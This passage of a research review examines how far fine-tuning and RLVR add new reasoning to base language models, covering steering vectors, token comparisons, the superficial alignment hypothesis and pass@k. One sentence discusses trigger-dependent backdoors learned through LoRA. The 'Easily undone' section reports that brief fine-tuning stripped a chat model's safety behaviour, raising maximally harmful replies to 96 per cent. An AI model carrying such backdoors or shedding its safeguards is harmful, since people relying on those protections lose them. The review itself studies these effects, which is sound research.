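3. As the base model worked on a new problem, the reasoning model read the text so far, and its activations determined which vector to add and when.

In a revised version of the paper from 2026, they compared reasoning models trained in different ways. A score of 100 per cent means that the hybrid closed the whole gap in accuracy between the base model and the reasoning model, and a negative score means that it did worse than the base model:

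| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | RLVR | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | RLVR | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | RLVR | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | RLVR | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Distillation | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% |
| R1-Distill 8B | Distillation | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% |
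| R1-Distill 14B | Distillation | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RLVR | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

The hybrids based on RLVR models closed 76 per cent of the gap on average, with steering applied to only about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RLVR mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, whereas distillation also changes the steps themselves. They acknowledge that the distilled models may instead have scored low because the method failed to find good vectors.

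Control experiments on two of the RLVR pairs show that the choice of vector matters. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the hybrids recovered about 77 per cent of the gap with the right vectors and 20 to 28 per cent with vectors from randomly chosen categories. Random directions widened the gap.

But the reasoning model contributes more than timing. Choosing when to check a calculation may require detecting an error, which is part of reasoning. On MATH-500, the two larger RLVR hybrids also left 40 to 50 per cent of the gap unexplained.

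The size of the gap depends heavily on the test conditions. In the first version of the paper, the Qwen2.5 32B base model scored 92.6 per cent on GSM8K, and the hybrid built with QwQ-32B recovered 57.9 per cent of a 3.8-point gap. In the revision, the same base model scored about 70 per cent, and the same pairing recovered 29.1 per cent of a 28-point gap. Because the base model itself didn't change, some of the gap that steering closes may come from prompts, answer format or length limits.

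### Reinforcement learning on a solvable game

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used GRPO to train three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on tic-tac-toe, a game simple enough to list every position and its best moves. The trained models chose a best move in 27 to 76 per cent of positions. The original models did so in 0.4 to 8 per cent when forced to use the same answer format.

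Much of this gain must come from learning to make legal moves, since random legal moves would score far higher than the original models did. In positions with at least five legal moves, a random legal move is a best move 39 per cent of the time. The strongest trained model scored 64 per cent, so it had learned some strategy, but less than the size of the gain suggests.

Nagar and Tan then trained classifiers to read concepts from the activations, scored so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both before and after the model's training, the classifiers scored 1 on whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. Their scores stayed at about 0.86 for the strategic situation, such as having to block the opponent, and about 0.69 for board symmetry. The training did change how prominent the concepts were. In a middle layer, the stage of the game became a main axis along which positions differed,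 while whose turn it was became less prominent.

Nagar and Tan conclude that reinforcement learning reorganised existing features and added no new abstractions. Their patching experiments, which replaced the model's activations on one board with those from another, show that the prominent features don't necessarily decide the move. Patching at layer 25 of 28 made the model choose the other board's best move in 66 of 100 cases, but patching at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect.

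The researchers took these measurements at the end of the prompt, before the models wrote any reasoning, so the measurements would miss anything the models worked out while writing. The researchers also tested only a fixed list of concepts. The models still played better without any of those concepts becoming easier to read from their internal activity. A model can improve at a task by making better use of information it already represents.

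### Does one vector mean a superficial change?

A constant vector is the same for every question, so it can't contain the answers to individual problems. If adding one makes a model solve many more problems, the model must already have had most of the abilities it uses to solve them. But the vector may still change what the model computes, and its effect depends on where researchers add it.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used RLVR to train a single steering vector at one layer while the rest of the model stayed frozen. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap to full training. No later layer can process this vector, so it only changes token scores, and it mostly made "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt looks like a change of style, but it raised accuracy by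 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain.

Vectors added at earlier layers worked differently from the last-layer vector. By the end of the network, their average effects resembled one another (cosines of at least 0.75) much more than they resembled the effect of the last-layer vector (cosine of about 0.21). A vector added one layer earlier gave a larger gain than the last-layer vector. When the researchers added it after the final layer, where no layer could process it, it had about the same effect as the last-layer vector. The extra gain therefore came from the final layer's processing, mainly in its neurons rather than its attention. Sinii and colleagues had previously found that vectors added at all layers together could match full fine-tuning.

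Adding a constant vector can also produce behaviour that seems to need a more complex change. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied models that draw conclusions from observations scattered across their fine-tuning data. In many cases, LoRA had essentially learned to add one constant vector, which pushed the model towards a general concept and changed its behaviour in many related situations. This held even for backdoors, where a model should behave differently only when a trigger is present. Since the added vector was the same with or without the trigger, the rest of the network must have made the behaviour depend on the trigger.

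Raina and colleagues take their steering vector from the final layer, where it can affect only the choice of tokens. They evaluated their steered models on alignment ratings, agreement with preferences, toxicity and overlap with reference answers. A steered model could do well on all four measures without reproducing any change DPO made to how a model selects facts, chains inferences or uses tools.

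## How much of what fine-tuning teaches is style?

Much of the difference between a base model and a chatbot is style, but some changes that researchers count as style also affect how the model works out its answers. In one study, changing only the output layer reproduced nearly all of fine-tuning's improvement on toxic and harmful prompts, and between 25 and 62 per cent of its improvement in mathematics. The debate is hard to follow because researchers use "superficial" in three senses. They may mean that a change takes little information to specify, that it shows only in the wording of answers, or that further training easily undoes it. Evidence that a change is superficial in one sense is often weak evidence that it is superficial in the others.

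### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if alignment mainly teaches a format, a small set of examples in a consistent style should be enough. They tested this in 2023 by training LIMA from the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using only supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. They took 750 of these from community websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote or adapted the other 250.

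Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with other models' answers to the same 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's for 43 per cent of the prompts, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, for 65 per cent. They also tended to prefer LIMA to Alpaca 65B, which started from the same LLaMA model but was fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

The Alpaca comparison best isolates the effect of fine-tuning because both models had the same pretraining. It shows that a few good examples can beat many weaker ones. The comparison with GPT-4 also reflects differences in pretraining. The workers judged only which answer they preferred, on requests such as those for parenting advice or a recipe, so the experiment provides little evidence about mathematics or multi-step reasoning.

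### Comparing models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing the predictions of base and chat models:

1. The chat model answers a question, always choosing its most probable token.
2. At each position, the base model receives the question and the chat model's answer so far.
3. The researchers record where the chat model's next token ranks among the base model's predictions.

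A token counted as "shifted" if the base model ranked it below third. Llama 2 7B ranked 77.7 per cent of its chat version's tokens first and 92.2 per cent in its top three, although the chat version had been trained with both SFT and RLHF. The shifted tokens were mostly words such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", openings of lists, and the beginnings of apologies and refusals. Words that carried the facts were usually unshifted. Two models trained with SFT alone showed a similar pattern, and the differences between base and tuned models were smaller later in an answer.

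Lin and colleagues then prompted base models with general instructions and three chatbot-style example answers. Without any further training, these models matched or beat Mistral 7B-Instruct and Llama 2 70B-Chat in ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and clarity.

One weakness of the token comparison is that the base model is always given the chat model's text. If the chat model starts with a good plan, the base model may predict every later token even though it would never have produced that plan. The share of shifted tokens also doesn't measure their importance. In a 300-token answer, 7.8 per cent is about 23 tokens, and changing a single digit can make an answer wrong.

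### A few tokens can decide the answer

The Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba tested the importance of such tokens after RLVR in *Sparse but Critical* (2026). They compared the Qwen2.5 32B base model with two RLVR versions of it, SimpleRL and DAPO. The predictions were almost identical at more than 98 per cent of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83 per cent for DAPO. The team then let one model write the answer but took the next token from the other wherever their predictions differed enough. These are the results on the 2024 AIME problems:

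| Model writing the answer | Source of replacement tokens | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2 | over 25 |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5 | under 8.3 |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2 | over 44 |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8 | under 8.5 |

A small number of tokens therefore accounted for the whole gain. Many of the replacements looked interchangeable to a human reader. Where the models' predictions differed substantially, the RLVR model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80 per cent of the time. Lin and colleagues' method would probably not have counted most of these tokens as shifted.

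The base model may still have needed more than a change of wording. The RLVR model chose each token based on the whole solution so far, and that choice may have depended on reasoning that the base model could not do. The same swap between an SFT model and its DPO version would show whether preference tuning also works through a few decisive tokens.

SFT changes predictions at more positions than RLVR does, according to both *Sparse but Critical* and *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). In the second study, reinforcement learning on mathematics mainly changed predictions of logical words such as "But" and "So", while SFT also affected many words unrelated to the task.

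The shifts also last longer in reasoning models than in ordinary chatbots. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models that had no reasoning training. The models' first choices differed at about 20 per cent of positions early in the answer and about 30 per cent later. The differences were concentrated at the start of sentences, in words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". A small reasoning model's choices matched the large one's much more often, so size alone doesn't explain the gap.

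*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the decisive tokens are early choices about how to approach a problem. Words related to planning made up 14 per cent of the positions where the base and reasoning models disagreed most, compared with 2 per cent of all positions. Most of the strongest disagreements were therefore unrelated to planning. A base model with 0.6 billion parameters outperformed its own post-trained version when a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters supplied about 8 per cent of the tokens, but this gain reflects the larger model's size as well as its training.

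### Changing only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is style. They defined superficial knowledge as what a model can gain by restyling its tokens, without changing how it processes the relationships between them. To isolate it, they left all the earlier layers of a base model alone and changed only the output layer, which acts on the final activations h:

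scores = (W + ΔW)h.

They trained ΔW to make the base model's probabilities match those of the chat model on about 3,000 questions, then tested it on new ones. From their results, one can calculate the share of the chat model's improvement that the new output layer recovered:

| Model | Mathematics | Truthfulness | Toxicity | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
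| Llama 2 13B | 62% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 25% | 74% | 100% | 93% |
| Qwen 3B | 38% | 74% | 100% | 100% |

The paper's main-text figure of 58 per cent for mathematics covers only the two Llama models, and the other two models recovered much less. The method also worked better near the start of an answer than later. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to reasoning and the ability to combine information from the context. In one problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The restyled model multiplied 3 by 60 and ignored "three times a week", while the chat model gave the right answer, 540 metres.

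The output layer of Llama 2 7B contains about 131 million parameters, ten million times as many as the 13 that were enough for large gains in RLVR. The experiment therefore tests whether the change can be made at the last stage of the model, but it doesn't test whether the change requires little information.

### When style includes the steps

Another of Chen and colleagues' examples shows how hard it is to separate style from reasoning. A customer buys 3 dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and 6 dozen small cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output layer, it began "To find the total cost" and multiplied each price by the number of dozens, correctly getting $204, $160 and $330. It then added these incorrectly, getting $894 instead of $694.

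If style is whatever can change while the content stays the same, the three multiplications are not style, because the base model's answer did not contain them. Chen and colleagues, however, count the step-by-step structure as style. A new output layer can add such steps because each word the model generates becomes part of its input. Once the new layer produces a different opening, the unchanged layers receive different text and compute something different. Sinii and colleagues found a similar effect when they added the word "To" to each prompt. Even Zhou and colleagues suspected that their consistent answer format helped LIMA form a chain of thought.

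Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, separated the wording of reasoning from its structure. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long solutions written by another model, then repeated the training with altered versions of the solutions. These are the average accuracies on four mathematics benchmarks:

| Training solutions | Accuracy (%) |
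|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, leaving the final explanation | 49.5 |

Removing the typical reasoning words preserved about two-thirds of the gain, while shuffling the steps eliminated it. When the researchers deleted two-thirds of the steps, the model used reasoning words 45 times as often as before fine-tuning and wrote answers nine times as long, but its accuracy fell to 53.5 per cent. The words that stand out in token comparisons may therefore be signs of a useful structure that can work without them. The paper's title says that content doesn't matter, but the result with all digits replaced shows that it matters somewhat.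 These results concern SFT, and preference tuning might teach structure differently.

LoRA worked about as well as full fine-tuning in this study, but other researchers have found that it mainly teaches surface features. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA changed predictions mostly at the beginnings of sentences, while full fine-tuning changed them throughout the answer. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026), a rank-32 LoRA model predicted new conversations better than a fully fine-tuned one (a loss of 0.81 against 0.89) but followed multi-step procedures less well, so a model can match the wording of its training data without learning the procedure behind it. The paper traces the failure to late turns, where LoRA's loss rose from 0.92 to 0.97. But full fine-tuning ended with a higher loss on those turns, 1.00, so the losses alone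 don't explain why LoRA did worse at following procedures.

### More examples, fewer reasoning errors

If fine-tuning taught only style, its benefits should run out after a few examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this by fine-tuning Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction-following or questions that require several facts. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

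P ∝ D^(1/b).

If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The trend can't continue indefinitely because accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent.

They then had GPT-4o classify the mistakes Llama 3 models made on mathematics and multi-step questions. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 training examples, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full training sets of 7,500 examples for mathematics and 2,700 for multi-step questions.

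The kind of training example also mattered. Llama 3 8B scored 14.7 per cent on GSM8K after training on LIMA's 1,000 examples and 46.5 per cent after training on 1,000 GSM8K problems. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to the mathematics problems, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's 84 per cent of the time and the other model's less than 1 per cent of the time. Preference comparisons like those supporting the original hypothesis can therefore miss a large difference in ability.

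Raghavendra and colleagues also put news from after the model's pretraining into the prompt and asked questions that required one more step. If the prompt named the singer of a hit song, for example, the question might ask who the singer's father was. The base model answered 34 per cent correctly, and a version trained on older multi-step questions answered 71 per cent. A version trained on LIMA's examples answered 48 per cent, so learning to answer in a chatbot's format could explain some of the improvement but probably not all of it.

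None of these results proves that the base model lacked the ability. Training on more examples may have made it more reliable at using a method it already had, especially since the GSM8K solutions followed a fixed routine of asking and answering smaller questions. Raghavendra and colleagues also studied only SFT.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model learns from its examples:

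EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL.

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, and L is the final model's average loss on new examples. If the losses on four examples are 4, 2, 1 and 1 bits and the final loss is 1 bit, the model has absorbed 8 − 4 = 4 bits of information that is useful beyond those examples. In one of their simplified models of learning, learning the format adds a burst of information at the start and learning the capability adds more later, which resembles Raghavendra and colleagues' pattern. They recommend measuring only the answer's tokens, so that learning the format doesn't hide slower learning of the task.

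### The shortest program that reaches a score

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues define the hypothesis in terms of information. The complexity of a task T at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program P that reaches the score:

C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

C(T, δ | θ) is the same quantity when the program can also use a pretrained model's weights θ, which don't count towards its length. In this framework, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that C(T, δ) is large and C(T, δ | θ) is small for many useful tasks.

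No one can calculate these minimum lengths exactly, but any working program gives an upper limit. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score on GSM8K to 72.2 per cent. Without adaptation, the three models in the study scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent. The Olmo 3 checkpoint came from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before midtraining on worked solutions, so midtraining can't explain the result.

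The definition puts three kinds of evidence on one scale. A program can contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or the weights of a small adapter, and in each case its length can be counted in bits. For Olmo 3 7B on GSM8K, prompts worked best among the shortest programs, training examples in the middle range and adapters among the longest. Success with few examples, few parameters or a prompt alone is therefore the same kind of evidence, namely that a short program exists. (The almost unchanged effective rank that Wu and colleagues cited is different, because it doesn't provide a program.)

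The target score also helps to reconcile the findings of Zhou and colleagues with those of Raghavendra and colleagues. Reaching 78.4 per cent on GSM8K with Olmo 3 32B took a program about the size of a single image file, but much longer programs brought little further improvement. Adaptation can therefore take little information up to a certain score and much more beyond it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found that training only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B produced neither short programs nor high accuracy, so a change that takes little information to specify may still need to reach deeper layers.

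However, a program's length doesn't show what the program changes. The 35-byte instruction "Multiply each price by the quantity" would correct the base model's reasoning in the bakery problem. Imitating a particular novelist's voice changes only style but might take many pages of examples. The definition also ignores running time, so a short program could train a model for weeks. In principle, the complexity without the pretrained model would show whether the model's knowledge was essential, but the researchers could not estimate that complexity.

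Post-training itself may still add a lot of information to a model. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, whereas the post-trained version gained little from programs longer than 10,000 bits. Post-training had apparently put most of the necessary information into the weights, although its data included the GSM8K training problems.

### Easily undone

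Safety training is often superficial in the third sense. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B-Chat on a small dataset designed to change the model's identity, and the share of harmful requests that drew responses with the highest harmfulness rating rose from 0 to 96 per cent. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed. Even training on ordinary instructions raised the share to 20 per cent. Adding back a simple correction to the token scores, which they had extracted from the original chat model, reduced the share from 96 to 8 per cent.

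*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) discusses this fragility alongside the superficial alignment hypothesis, citing evidence that alignment mostly changes early and stylistic tokens. The hypothesis could explain why refusals are fragile, since they often depend on the first few words of an answer. But fine-tuning can also damage abilities that have little to do with style. One of Abro and Tahir's models lost nearly all its accuracy in mathematics after training on medical questions. The ease with which training undoes a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour was a matter of style.

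## Does fine-tuning add reasoning that the base model lacked?

RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Given a few hundred attempts at each problem, a base model often solves about as many problems as its RLVR version. But RLVR can also teach a model to choose a suitable method, combine skills into longer chains and recover from mistakes. Researchers disagree about whether this is new reasoning, partly because they measure ability in different ways.

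### Counting success over many attempts

If a model solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time will usually fail if it gets one attempt, but it has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, averaged over all the problems in a benchmark.

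Sampling exactly k answers per problem gives a noisy result. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore sample a larger number, n, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong answers. With ten answers, two of them right, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no right answer, so pass@5 is 0.78.

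Neither success nor failure on this measure is conclusive. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has about an 8 per cent chance of failing 256 attempts in a row. Lucky guesses can also count as successes. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64 per cent chance of finding the correct answer at least once in 1,024 attempts.

### Base models catch up

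Yue and colleagues compared RLVR models with their starting models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Most of the mathematics models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and one was Llama 3.1 8B. The RLVR models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts per problem.

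The researchers also trained Qwen2.5 7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. These are the scores on problems outside the training set, in per cent:

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
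| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Single-attempt accuracy rose steeply while coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, hardly changed at first and then fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that base models consistently overtake RLVR models when given many attempts at each problem, but their figures are more mixed. All six reinforcement learning algorithms they tried gave slightly higher coverage than the base model on MATH-500, and three of the six did on Omni-MATH. The firmer finding is that large gains in single-attempt accuracy came with almost no gain in coverage.

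Results for individual problems fit this pattern. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5 7B solved 23 of 30 problems at least once, and its RLVR version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, which are much harder to pass by luck, the starting model solved 23 and the RLVR model solved 20, including one that the starting model missed.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses in mathematics by reading the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. The AIME check covered only six or seven problems per model. The base models were also given no worked examples in the prompt, which probably lowered their scores, so a favourable prompt can't explain why they caught up with the RLVR models.

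Less varied answers explain only part of the lost coverage. Raising the RLVR model's sampling temperature, which makes its choice of tokens more random, increased coverage a little but left it below the base model's. By contrast, a distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, had coverage well above its base model's at every k.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The researchers found 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose its most probable token, but got right after RLVR. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model, it solved all 29 at least once. Its average success rate on a single attempt at these problems was 23.5 per cent.

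A base model can have high coverage and still solve problems unreliably. A model that gets each step right 60 per cent of the time, with independent errors, solves a ten-step problem in 0.6 per cent of attempts, but has a 79 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raised its accuracy on each step to 90 per cent, it would solve the problem in 35 per cent of single attempts. Pass@256 would understate this improvement because it was already 79 per cent before training.

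### Longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would let RLVR models overtake their base models. According to *Steepest Paths First* (Lin, Fang and Yan, 2026), *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports lasting pass@k gains from prolonged training in several domains. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA describes a similar effort that used about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours over eight successive runs.

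Long training runs can stall because the penalty for moving away from the reference model comes to dominate. NVIDIA's researchers therefore periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model they were training. Average single-attempt scores rose by 14.7 per cent in mathematics, 13.9 per cent in programming and 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles.

These gains are in pass@1, the share of problems solved on the first attempt, so they don't show whether the model learned to solve problems that the starting model couldn't solve even with many attempts. The starting model was a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so it had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning. The large gain on puzzles could reflect new skills or the starting model's unfamiliarity with the tasks.

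*Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) finds that RLVR versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B kept a clear lead over their base models as the number of attempts per problem (k) rose to 16, while the lead narrowed for Qwen2.5 1.5B. It attributes the lasting lead to new reasoning patterns. But Yue and colleagues' base models often needed many more than 16 attempts to catch up, so the two results are compatible.

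### Choosing and combining known skills

In controlled tasks, researchers can decide which skills a model has before reinforcement learning begins. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) used an unfamiliar arithmetic with eleven numbers, whose symbols changed from problem to problem. In some problems, the model had to find the result of applying several operations to a starting number, which is easier to do by working forwards. In others, it had to find the starting number from the result, which is easier to do by working backwards.

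The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on solutions that worked forwards, backwards or in a random mixture of the two. All three versions solved about 80 per cent of problems with two to five steps. The researchers then trained each one with GRPO on problems with six to nine steps. Accuracy levelled off at about 60 per cent for the forward-only model and 50 per cent for the backward-only model, but reached at least 95 per cent for the mixed one.

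The mixed model had learned to match the method to the problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods emerge and conclude that reinforcement learning mainly selects and refines patterns from earlier training. Before reinforcement learning, the mixed model would often have hit on the right method by chance within a few attempts, so the ability would count as already present under pass@k. But recognising which method a problem needs is part of reasoning, and the model did not do that until after reinforcement learning.

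Other experiments test whether models can combine skills in new ways. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a task in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree of operations. After reinforcement learning, models solved problems with more numbers than in training and with tree shapes absent from training. The models learned balanced solutions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and still struggled when the nesting was on the right, as in a − (b × (c + d)).

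Training a model on separate skills doesn't reliably teach it to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compares training on single operations on data structures with training on sequences of operations. Training on single operations often improved accuracy on those operations, but didn't reliably improve accuracy on sequences. This suggests that combining steps is partly a separate skill.

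*Composition-RL* (2026) applies the same idea to ordinary reasoning problems, by linking two so that the answer to the first becomes part of the second. The researchers tested the models on chains of three, which they had not trained on:

| Model size | RLVR on single problems (%) | RLVR on linked pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3 | 69.4 |
| 8 billion | 46.4 | 73.7 |
| 14 billion | 70.1 | 80.4 |
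| 30 billion | 58.5 | 78.4 |

Reinforcement learning can extend a chain of operations only if the model sometimes completes one, because rewards carry no information when every answer is wrong. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tests this with chains of four text operations, such as rotating a string and changing its case. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3 per cent. After supervised training on combined operations, the model scored about 40 per cent, and reinforcement learning raised this to about 50 per cent with half as many training tokens. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) also finds that adding reinforcement learning to supervised fine-tuning substantially improves accuracy on chains of different lengths.

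### Six directions that release a habit

Lin, Fang and Yan tried to distinguish abilities that RLVR draws out of a model from those it adds. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, an instruction-tuned model, on MATH with GRPO. Their prompt template inserted an empty thinking block, which suppressed the model's usual long reasoning. After 40 steps, accuracy on held-out problems had risen from 44.0 to 70.4 per cent, averaged over three runs.

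They used the Fisher information matrix to find the directions in which small changes to the weights most affect the model's answers. To calculate it, they sampled answers from the untrained model and found the gradient, G, of each answer's log-probability with respect to all the weights. The matrix is the average of GGᵀ over the answers. If the weights move a small distance ε along a direction v of length 1, the answer probabilities change by about

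KL ≈ ½ε² vᵀFv.

If vᵀFv is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, a step of 0.1 changes the output by 0.5 in the first direction and 0.005 in the second. Singular value decomposition ranks the directions of a single matrix's update by how far the weights moved. The Fisher matrix ranks directions through the whole model by how much moving along them would change the output, and it can be computed without an update or correct answers.

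The researchers estimated three sensitive directions from each half of a set of 1,024 problems. The leading directions from the two halves had nearly identical effects on token probabilities. Half of the strongest direction's energy was in roughly 6,000 of the model's 596 million weights.

Moving the untrained model along this one direction raised held-out accuracy by 13.8 points and made answers 4.2 times as long. Random shifts of the same size changed accuracy by about 1 point. The researchers found the direction without labels, but they took the size of the shift from a model trained with RLVR, so the procedure still depended partly on rewards. Doubling the shift made many answers run past the length limit, and accuracy on a separate set of problems fell to 36.7 per cent, below the untrained model's 45.5 per cent.

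The extra text helped because most of it came before the model answered. When the researchers instead made the model less likely to stop, it mostly repeated itself after answering, and accuracy did not improve.

GRPO lengthened the answers even though, among answers to the same problem, longer ones were slightly less likely to be right. Lin, Fang and Yan explain this by splitting the relationship between length and reward into separate directions. The covariance between length and reward is the sum of the directions' contributions, but a gradient step multiplies each contribution by its direction's sensitivity. If a direction with sensitivity 100 contributes +0.01 and directions with sensitivity 1 contribute −0.05 in total, the covariance is −0.04, but the predicted effect on length is 100 × 0.01 − 0.05 = +0.95. This calculation correctly predicted whether answers would lengthen or shorten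 in all three settings they tried.

### What the rest of the update adds

The researchers then split the 40-step update into the part within the six directions and everything else, and added each part to the untrained model:

| Added to the untrained model | Held-out accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.0 | 577–586 |
| Shift along the strongest direction | 57.8 | 2,465 |
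| Six directions | 59.7 | 2,347–3,626 |
| Everything else | 51.5 | 699–970 |
| Both parts | 69.7 | 2,397–3,032 |
| Full RLVR, as trained | 70.4 | 2,395–2,964 |

The six directions alone reproduced about 60 per cent of the accuracy gain and nearly all of the growth in length. Adding the rest of the update raised accuracy by another 8.3 to 11.7 points, depending on the run. This second gain depended on correct rewards. When the rest of the update came from a run with shuffled rewards, accuracy was 4.7 to 7.2 points lower than with the six directions alone.

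However, the split does not cleanly separate style from reasoning. When the researchers blocked the six directions throughout training, accuracy still rose by 15.6 points and answers still grew longer, so training can lengthen answers in other ways. The rest of the update also affects format. On GSM8K, which the model had not trained on, it raised accuracy under strict scoring from 13.9 to 20.8 per cent and the share of answers in the required format from 26.3 to 38.4 per cent. Accuracy among correctly formatted answers therefore rose only from about 53 to 54 per cent, so nearly all of the accuracy gain came from format.

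A test without written reasoning gives stronger evidence that the model's calculations changed. Lin, Fang and Yan trained Qwen3 8B to answer GSM8K problems with only a number, and supplied the answer marker themselves. RLVR raised accuracy from 17.7 to 27.4 per cent. Answers averaged 3.5 tokens, so longer explanations can't account for the improvement.

Error recovery also improved. The researchers cut off 193 partial solutions after an intermediate step, changed one digit in that step, and asked the model to continue. The untrained model reached the right answer 8.8 per cent of the time, and the best shift along the strongest direction raised this to 17.9 per cent. After 100 steps of RLVR, the three models recovered in 43 to 53 per cent of attempts. They rarely started over, and about half of the successful continuations mentioned the altered digit early on.

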